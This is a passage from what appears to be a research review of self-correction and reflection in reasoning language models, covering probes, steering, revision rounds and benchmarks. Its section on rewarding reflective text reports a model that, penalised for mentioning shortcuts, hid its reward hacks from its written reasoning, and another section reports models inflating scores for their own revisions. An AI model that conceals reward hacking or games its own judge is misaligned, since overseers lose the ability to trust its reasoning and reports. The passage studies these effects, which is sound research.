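Harder problems could cause both more shifts and more wrong answers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for differences between problems, the deficit on MATH-500 shrank from about 18 points to 8, and the advantage on crosswords was no longer distinguishable from chance. Shifts did not become more helpful as training went on.

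Even comparing traces for a single problem can't show that changing strategy does harm, because the model may do so only when an attempt is already going badly. Suppose 70% of attempts go smoothly and 90% of those succeed. The other 30% run into trouble. In half of those the model changes strategy and succeeds 30% of the time, and in the other half it carries on and succeeds 10% of the time. Attempts with a change of strategy are then right 30% of the time and attempts without one 76%, even though changing strategy tripled the chance of success in the attempts that ran into trouble.

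The other models in this study were also much weaker than DeepSeek-R1. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 changed strategy, at most 0.25% of traces in one place and 4.96% in another.

How often a model "reconsiders" depends heavily on how reconsidering is defined. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts backtracking more broadly and, at one of its thresholds, finds it in 93% to 96% of right AIME traces and nearly all wrong ones. Right and wrong traces differ more in timing, as right traces usually backtrack earlier and wrong ones continue towards the end. In the last part of AIME 2024 traces, the measured probability of backtracking was 4% to 5% in right traces and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Early backtracking could include useful repairs that an audit of candidate answers would miss, while late backtracking may be a sign that the model is stuck.

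*ReasonOps* (2026) finds that reflective steps are more common overall in wrong traces than in correct ones, but the difference is less clear on hard problems, where proposing hypotheses may help.

### Why some studies find larger benefits

Several studies report that reconsidering helps far more than Kang and colleagues found. They mostly measure something different.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted arithmetic errors into reasoning traces and found that Qwen3-4B visibly recovered in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. Three models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces visibly recovered in under 6% of the GSM8K cases. In traces without inserted errors, the models reached a wrong answer in their reasoning and then gave the right final answer on at most 1.9% of problems, partly because they rarely reached a wrong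 answer to begin with. Inserted errors are easier to fix than a model's own mistakes.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro explicitly asked their 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider, giving it a second pass with a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and broke 23,500 right ones, which works out to about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and there is little sign that it distinguished wrong answers from right ones when revising.

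A model that just answered again would be expected to repair as many answers as it broke, so the second pass did add something. Weak first attempts may explain part of the gain. In the PAG paper, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues measured a Qwen2.5 model of the same size at 53.2% on MATH problems before training, far above the 32.2% first-attempt score here. The reconsideration prompt may have helped partly by giving the model a better chance to finish or state its answer. On crosswords, where the gain was 0.45 points, repairs and breaks were almost equal.

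More detailed prompts can help further. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer, then asked the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, with examples of how to do so. The models corrected 43 of the 62. Because all 62 answers were wrong, the test doesn't show how often the same prompt would have led the models to change right answers to wrong ones. It also doesn't show how many of the 62 a plain second try would have fixed.

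How much reflection appears to help also depends on what a study counts as the first answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal states instead of written text, and records the leading option after each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model held one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. These cases were 34% more accurate than the rest, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. But the leading option partway through the computation is more like a first impression than a finished solution, so later steps have more to improve.

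Newer models may also reflect more usefully. When Chen, Wu and colleagues tested MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring was more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, unlike in the earlier models. This is only a correlation, and the model still rarely identified the cause of an error.

### Using the audit as a training signal

When a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, ordinary GRPO discourages the good reasoning along with the bad. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of a right answer "answer drift". Its method, DASH, uses candidate answers to assign credit more finely. It finds them by matching phrases such as "the answer is", so it doesn't need another language model.

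Suppose the right answer is 15 and the candidates are 12, 15, 15 and 18. DASH reinforces the text between 12 and the first 15, reinforces the confirmation less, and discourages the text that leads to 18. The text before the first candidate gets a weak positive signal. The whole trace also earns partial credit,

$$r_{\text{drift}} = r_{\text{incorrect}} + \delta\left(1-\frac{L_{\text{post-drift}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

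where $\delta$ sets the size of the credit and the fraction is the share of the trace that comes after the drift. A trace that abandons the right answer near the end therefore earns more than one that does so early and keeps going.

On a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, adding DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 57.0% to 57.5% with GRPO and from 58.1% to 59.5% with Dr. GRPO. It also often raised the share of traces that recovered after a wrong candidate answer. However, it lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5% with Dr. GRPO. On two other models, DASH raised average accuracy by 1.5 and 4.1 points with GRPO.

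The partial credit seems essential. Without it, the GRPO version scored 54.6%, below both plain GRPO and the untrained model's 55.7%, so dividing credit between segments was not enough by itself to improve this model. Like an improvement bonus, DASH also rewards moving from a wrong candidate to a right one, so anyone using it should check that the model doesn't start committing to wrong answers early in order to correct them.

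## Testing whether the written reflection does the correcting

An audit can show that a model's answer changed from 12 to 15 after the word "wait". It can't show that the words in between caused the change, because the model might have given 15 anyway. Three claims about reflective text are often merged, although they make different predictions:

| Claim | The answer the model favours internally | Effect of removing the text |
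|---|---|---|
| The text is idle | Stays the same throughout | None |
| The text is a late report | Changes before the text shows it | None |
| The text does the work | Changes as the model writes | The correction is lost |

Researchers can test the middle column by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can test the last column by adding or removing reflection. They need the activations to distinguish idle text from a late report, because removing either leaves the final answer unchanged. To show that the text causes the correction, they have to add or remove it, because a change that follows a sentence may have another cause. A single trace can contain all three cases.

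### Reading the answer before the text gives it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large reasoning models, through four-option questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science problems. They cut each trace at many points and predicted the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

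- A probe, which is a small trained classifier, used the model's activations up to the cut.
- Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, which was another language model, read the words so far and named the option they pointed to, or none.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". They measure it by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rise, so a score of zero means they rise at the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227.

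The probe learned only from MMLU questions and was less accurate on GPQA, so it could have missed early answers there. But forced answering, which needs no probe, gave R1 a score of 0.010 on GPQA, almost the same as the score from the probe.

One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

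Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe came to predict the answer that would be correct in Python 2, with 90% confidence. At step 38, the text turned to the difference between the two versions, and the probe's output changed at about the same time.

Boppana and colleagues also stopped R1 once the probe was confident enough and took the probe's answer. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a lower confidence threshold kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. Much of the later text was therefore not needed for the answer, even on the harder questions. The saved tokens include all the reasoning after the stopping point, including ordinary calculation.

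Whether a question needs written reasoning also depends on the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI, found that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning. As base models improve, more of the written reflection on a given question may have no effect on the answer.

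### Whether turning points match changes of belief

Those results concern reasoning text in general. To study reflection, Boppana and colleagues used the monitor model to mark the steps in R1's reasoning that contained backtracking, a realisation or a reconsideration. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, which were 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces.

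The confident traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 0.053 against 0.096. A difference of about two to one doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The published rates imply that about 15% of R1's turning points were in traces where its favoured answer never wavered, and these are the best candidates for reflection that had no effect on the answer.

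Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points are genuine when they appear. Turning points are less frequent in confident traces, which fits that conclusion, but those traces also tend to come from easier questions. A model that had only learned to write "wait" on questions that look difficult would produce the same pattern.

Timing could help show whether the written reflection causes a correction or reports one the model has already made. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20% in the probe's confidence in its leading answer and checked whether a turning point in the text came within ten steps before or after. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one, as we would expect if the text reports the change late. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the jumps, which suggests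 that the text may drive the change. The results varied substantially with the window size and threshold, so the order remains unsettled.

### Strengthening and weakening reflection

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, intervened on reflection directly. They collected a model's activations at the token just before each "wait", which was often a full stop. For comparison, they took activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The difference between the two averages is a vector $v$, a direction in the model's internal space linked to reflection. While the model writes, they change its activation $h$ at one layer to

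$$\hat{h}=h+\alpha\,v\,\langle h,v\rangle$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ already points along $v$. The formula multiplies that component by $1+\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$. A small positive $\alpha$ therefore amplifies a tendency that is already present, and a small negative one dampens it. If an activation points away from reflection, a positive $\alpha$ pushes it further away.

They also tried adding the word "wait" when a model was about to finish early. Accuracy on MATH-500, with average length in tokens in brackets, was:

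| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" added | Reflection strengthened | Reflection weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on R1's traces | 84.1% (4,755) | 85.5% (10,122) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on R1's traces | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) | not given |

Weakening reflection shortened the two reasoning models' responses by 22% and 32% and lowered their scores by 0.9 and 1.5 points. Most of the removed text did not help, though the small drops suggest that some of it did.

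Strengthening reflection raised accuracy, but it also doubled the length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses, so extra computation could explain the gain. Length is an unlikely explanation for the Llama results, because adding "wait" gave longer responses than steering but lower accuracy. A poor starting score is also unlikely to account for all of Llama's 13.7-point gain, because Ma and colleagues measured a similar score of 48.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

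Some of the other gains are harder to interpret. The smallest reasoning model scored 14.0% on GPQA-Diamond before steering and 18.9% after. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers were probably unfinished or unreadable.

Steering affects accuracy through something linked to reflection, but not necessarily through the written words. It alters the model's internal state at every token, which might improve the reasoning directly and produce the extra reflective sentences as a by-product. Adding "wait" is a cleaner test of the text because it changes only what the model reads. On MATH-500 its effects were 1.4, 0.4 and −3.9 points, so the word by itself helped these models little.

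The same study gives some evidence that earlier text can trigger reflection. An untuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in 0.6% of its own responses. When Zhu and colleagues gave it a reasoning model's work up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time.

In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on R1's traces with ordinary instruction-tuned models on logic and number puzzles. The first group opened more sentences with words such as "wait" and "hmm", especially on harder puzzles, and got stuck in repeated reasoning less often. The researchers suggest that the reflective tone helps the models finish. But they did not add or remove reflective words, and the two groups differ in their whole fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show that reflection was the cause.

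They also treat reflective sentences as signs of uncertainty because the model assigned them low probabilities. Low probability is a poor measure of doubt about an answer, because the least probable sentences from their smallest reasoning model included "Good.", "That works." and "That's settled."

### The same error in two places

Tsui's planted-error experiment, described earlier, holds the error constant and changes only whether the user or the model appears to have made it. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

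$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model recovers from 90% of the user's errors and 30% of its own, its blind spot is 67%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the fourteen models without reasoning training.

The main evidence on written text comes from adding "Wait" after the error, which removed most of the blind spot. Only the text changed, so the added word clearly had an effect in these cases. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" may have worked partly by keeping the reply going. In one of Tsui's examples, a model gives 3 as the sum of 1 and 1 and then stops, so it has no chance to correct the error.

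A separate experiment shows that steering can trigger correction without an added word. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two placements of the error to get a "conversational-role direction". Shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards the user's side made them correct more errors in their own replies, while a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" shifted the activations along this direction by an average of 0.09 units or less, compared with one to three units for the steering, so the word must work mostly through a different mechanism.

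Internal changes can therefore trigger correction before the model writes any reflection. The model may still need to write out the corrected calculation to reach the right answer, so the text that follows may help produce the correction rather than only report it.

Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, but reinforcement learning isn't the only way to reduce it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of which were not about mathematics, and the average blind spot on three mathematical test sets fell by 76.0%. On two of the three sets, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces corrected its own errors slightly more often than errors presented as someone else's. Both models learned by imitation, so examples of correction can be enough to reduce the blind spot.

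Reinforcement learning also does not remove the blind spot in every setting. The Qwen3 models went through GRPO during training, and Qwen3-14B has a thinking mode and an ordinary mode that share weights. In thinking mode, it reached the right answer after 84.3% of errors planted in its own reply. In ordinary mode, it did so after only 11.7%, but adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%. After training, the model could correct these errors in both modes, but whether it did depended largely on the prompt's format.

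A model can have a small blind spot and still correct poorly. On errors taken from real model solutions, the fine-tuned Llama model had a blind spot of only 21%, but it recovered from 29.5% of the user's errors and 23.2% of its own.

This test, unlike Kou and colleagues' planted-error test, includes only flawed answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

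### A spectral account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They represent the model by an internal state $h_t$ at each step and study how a small error in the first state spreads to the last:

$$F_T=J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1$$

Each $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the previous state, so it describes how a small change in one affects the next. The spectral radius $\rho$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $F_T$. If $\rho$ is below 1, applying $F_T$ repeatedly eventually shrinks errors. The central claim is that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho\ge 1$, because its own errors then persist and distort its judgement.

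The argument assumes that each $J_t$ is bounded, that $F_T$ has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous one plus an update. The last assumption doesn't describe a standard transformer, the kind of network behind these models. In a transformer, each layer adds an update to the state within one token, and attention carries information between tokens.

The proof also treats a user's error as a fixed token in the input and the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state. But once a model has written a token, that token becomes part of its input too. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text and differ only in the markers showing who wrote them.

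A second theorem says that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its effect on the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds

$$\kappa^*=\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

At $\rho=1$ the threshold is zero, and above 1 it is negative, so any word with an effect would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous there, but their first theorem places the blind spot in that same range. To explain Tsui's result they assume $\rho=0.95$, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their estimate of 0.243 for "Wait". At 0.95, however, their theory predicts no blind spot for the word to remove.

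Their measurements fit the theory's main division. They estimate $\rho$ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary language models with blind spots above 60%, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. But reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and four models are too few to isolate $\rho$ as the cause. One of the two models they label as trained by reinforcement learning is a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces, so it too learned by imitation. The theory is better treated as a hypothesis about error propagation than as an established explanation.

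### Why rewarding reflective text is risky

Even if reflection sometimes helps, rewarding a model for writing it may not improve its answers, because training aimed at written reasoning can change the words without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often, but it didn't necessarily take fewer.

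Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detailed data from a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the last two measures track the same hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

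In a comparable run without the penalty on mentioning shortcuts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. No one has run the same test with a reward for reflection, but the incentive is similar. A model rewarded for admitting errors can earn that reward by writing "I made a mistake" after correct steps, or by making mistakes that are easy to admit.

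Such training would also spoil the measurements, because word counts and text-monitor scores would rise with the reward whether or not the model corrected more. Only interventions and before-and-after accuracy could reveal the difference. Bensal and colleagues' method is safer in this respect because it rewards a reflection only if the next attempt succeeds. Ma and colleagues' process-level reward likewise depends on whether a check reaches the right verdict, regardless of how reflective it sounds.

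## Using the trained model: more rounds, parallel samples and new tasks

Most of the models were trained to make two attempts at each problem, but a user can ask for more. The user can instead use the same computation to sample new answers in parallel, and can also give the model tasks very different from its training problems.

### More rounds of revision

Kumar and colleagues had three versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash make ten successive attempts at MATH problems. The untrained model's accuracy fluctuated but never exceeded its first-attempt level. The model fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right answers stopped improving after its second attempt. The SCoRe-trained model improved slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

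Gains would shrink even if the model revised equally well every time. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the accuracy after $t$ revisions as

$$\text{acc}_t = U-\alpha^t\,(U-\text{acc}_0)$$

where $\text{acc}_0$ is first-attempt accuracy and $U$ is a ceiling. If the repair rate $q$ and the break rate $d$ are the same in every round, then $U=q/(q+d)$ and $\alpha=1-q-d$. Each revision closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, because there are fewer wrong answers left to repair and more right ones to break.

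This effect is too small to explain SCoRe's plateau. Its repair rate on MATH was 14.5% and its break rate was 2.3%, which would limit accuracy to 86%. At those rates, ten attempts would raise accuracy from 60% to 81%. Actual accuracy leveled off not far above the second attempt's 64.4%, so the rates must have worsened in later rounds.

Later revisions probably repair fewer answers partly because the easy repairs come first. Suppose that, on each revision, 40 of 200 wrong answers have a 70% chance of being repaired and the other 160 have a 0.6% chance. The first revision then repairs about 29 answers, the second about 9 and the third 3 or 4. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the model's input quickly becomes unlike its training inputs. By the fifth attempt the input contains four earlier answers, whereas in training it never contained more than one.

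If drift matters, training on longer exchanges should help. Jiang and colleagues let their PAG-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B make up to eight attempts at MATH500 problems, stopping when it approved an answer. Accuracy kept rising over the later attempts, though by much less than after the first revision. Training on three attempts instead of two raised accuracy after eight attempts by 0.3 points, and training on four raised it by 1.0. These gains fit the drift explanation, but one point is only five of the 500 problems, and training on more attempts may have improved the early answers too.

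Cho and colleagues report steadier gains over several rounds of revising code, with the share of broken programs falling each time. Tang and colleagues tested their chart model, which receives its rendered chart or an error message, over five rounds. Its score rose from 83.5 on the first attempt to 86.5 on the fourth, then slipped to 86.4. The first revision improved 7.3% of the charts that had already rendered. The fourth improved only 2.4% of such charts and slightly lowered their average score, but the share of programs that ran kept rising over the five rounds, from 92.5% to 98.3%. The late rounds mostly helped by fixing crashes, which error messages clearly identify.

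### Revising or answering afresh

Instead of revising, the model could answer each problem several times and take a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compared voting with and without revision, allowing 32 solutions per problem. A vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. They did not report the same test for the model trained only on single attempts, whose first answers were slightly better than SCoRe's.

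Jiang and colleagues found a larger gain in efficiency with PAG on MATH500, which they put at fourfold. Eight answers, each checked and revised if necessary, beat the parallel setting they label $K=32$. By their definition, that setting has 64 independent answers, while PAG produces up to 16 answers and eight written checks. The ratio is therefore 64 texts to at most 24, or about 2.7.

Ratios like this can make a small gain in accuracy look large. Suppose voting scores 70.0% with 16 answers and 70.5% with 64. A method that scores 70.6% with 16 answers would need a quarter as many answers as voting to reach 70.5%, even though it is only 0.6 percentage points more accurate when both use 16.

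PAG's checks also help when the model doesn't revise its answers. Jiang and colleagues had the model check several independent answers and keep the one it rated most likely to be correct. This beat majority voting by about 1 point on MATH500 and 1.5 points on AIME 2024, though it required a check for every answer.

These comparisons count answers rather than tokens, and their models write short solutions. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested models that write long reasoning traces and had no special training in revision, including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With equal numbers of solutions, independent answers did better than successive revisions on both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

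Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap between parallel sampling and revision. The first was that parallel sampling ends with a vote or a selection, but adding the same step to the chains of revisions did not close the gap. The second was that revision makes the input longer. To test this, they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem. Accuracy was 62.2% without the extra code and 63.2% with the full amount, so length alone did not explain the gap.

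Their preferred explanation is that models explore less once they can see an earlier answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its previous programs, it eventually averaged under 2,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Successive solutions were also more alike than independent ones. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B repeated the same faulty counting argument in its seventh and eighth solutions, both times reaching 147 instead of the correct 735.

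Because their later attempts were so short, the revising models used fewer tokens than the models that outperformed them. Two studies that gave both methods the same number of tokens found that revising did better. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), Qwen3-30B scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher on GPQA-Diamond when it refined one answer than when it voted over several. The experimenters forced it to use its whole token budget, so it could not cut later rounds short.

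In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write, check and revise programs in rounds, with a separate reward for each step. This refinement beat parallel sampling at every token budget and scored about 49% against 45% at 160,000 tokens. Combining the two worked best.

The full system runs 16 independent threads of up to 16 rounds each. Majority voting doesn't work for programs because two correct programs can look different, so the system submits the program that passes the model's own checks most often. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds because a mistaken check can lead the model to spoil a correct program. The submitted program was correct about as often as the underlying model got at least one of 16 single answers right. The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

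| Comparison | Trained to revise? | Budget counted in | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Answers | Vote over revised answers |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | Yes | Answers | Vote over revised answers |
| Gu and colleagues, mathematics and code | No | Answers | Independent answers |
| *The Sequential Edge*, science questions | No | Tokens | Successive refinement |
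| Zhang and colleagues, code | Yes | Tokens | Refinement, and best of all both together |

Revision did better in every comparison that used a model trained to revise. But the studies also differ in their tasks, models and accounting, and none of them changed only the training while keeping the number of tokens equal.

### New problems and new tests

On HumanEval and ODEX, which played no part in training, Cho and colleagues' three small models kept a positive net gain, but two of them repaired far fewer of their wrong programs than on MBPP. The repair rates below follow from the published shares:

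| Model after CoCoS training | MBPP | HumanEval | ODEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 25% | 4% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 9% | 3% |

The break rate stayed under 3% on both new tests. The model's tendency to leave correct answers alone therefore carried over better than its ability to fix wrong ones, although harder problems could also lower the repair rate. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, since the new problems were also short Python tasks and the prompts showed the test cases, though the model could not run them. Rewording the revision request made little difference on MBPP, where five alternatives lowered second-attempt accuracy by an average of 0.8 points.

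Tang and colleagues' chart model shows a similar limit. On Plot2Code, a benchmark it had not trained on, one revision raised the share of programs that ran from 88.6% to 97.7%, but the score for matching the chart's text fell from 63.2 to 62.2. On ChartMimic, the model improved 7.3% of the charts that had already rendered and made 4.5% worse. GPT-4o, without this training, improved 22.4% and made 12.0% worse, for a larger average gain. Training made the smaller model less likely to make charts worse, but it was still not as good at improving them as a strong general model.

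### Which tasks suit revision

The prompted models that Stav and colleagues studied mostly gained from revision. The researchers expected revision to help when a model can check an answer against explicit constraints, rework a long chain of reasoning, or compare alternative moves in a game. To test the first two ideas, they had two other language models rate how easy answers were to verify and how much reasoning the tasks required in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Accuracy gains correlated with both ease of verification (0.65) and amount of reasoning (0.54). Accuracy improved little or not at all on tasks rated low on both, such as recommending films.

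The risk of revision turning a right answer wrong also depended on the task. On Boolean satisfiability, this happened on at most 2.1% of problems. On the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% correctly, but revision turned about 77% of those right answers wrong. Revision also corrected 12% of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5% because most of the first answers were wrong.

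These were prompted models, so training might reduce the damage. The study also doesn't compare the results with fresh answers or majority voting. Its clearest success is on Boolean satisfiability, where outside help is easy to get because a short program can check the answer.

### An open-ended task

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested eight models on a task with many possible right answers but strict rules. The models had to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

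The models either invented new questions or found existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three language models judged the questions, and the original model then reflected on each one that failed and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the judges had identified the failures, and the score could not fall, because the model retried only failed questions.

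Of the second tries that also failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first try. That is about 11 points above the 74.7% expected by chance, which is high because a few kinds of failure were very common. In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads and wrongly claimed that it was not part of the test. After reflecting, the model defended its choice and proposed the same puzzle again.

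Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having another chance. Their totals support this for one version of the task but not the other. When inventing questions, the models succeeded on 17% of first tries and about 13% of retries, so reflection seems to have added nothing. When searching for existing questions, they succeeded on 29% of first tries and about 44% of retries, which suggests that knowing about the failure helped.

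A plain retry did about as well as two of the three styles of reflection, and models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others. However, the judges agreed only moderately with human graders, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When the model judges its own revisions

Essays have no answer key and no final answers to vote on, so another copy of the model is the obvious judge of a revision. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of the model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds, and another copy scored each version and suggested changes. Human readers scored the essays using the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

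GPT-3.5's scores for its own edits climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On ideas, detail and style, the human scores stalled after one round or later declined. No training took place during the editing, so the model came to overrate its work just by revising it to satisfy its own judgement. (Training on a model's own verdicts carries a similar risk, as the earlier examples of lenient checking showed.)

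The inflation depended heavily on what the judge had seen. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was no longer statistically significant when the editor and judge saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 overrated its edits less, and the human scores for its later drafts rose. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones. *RefineBench* (2025) uses a separate model to mark each revision against a checklist. It compares revisions made without feedback with revisions made after the model being tested learns which items it missed.

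If people can't check the answers, they can't tell whether revision corrects more answers than it spoils, and rates measured on other problems are a poor guide. Qwen2.5-1.5B's repair rate was 20% on one set of short Python problems and 4% on another. A rise in the model's own scores for its answers isn't evidence of improvement either.

A safer approach is to keep both the first and revised answers and have qualified people compare a sample of the pairs that differ, without telling them which answer came first. If 60% of the changes improve the answer and 40% make it worse, about 100 comparisons would bring McNemar's $z$ to 2. If even experts can't judge a sample, a revised answer deserves no more trust than the first, but a disagreement between the two is still a reason to look for outside evidence.
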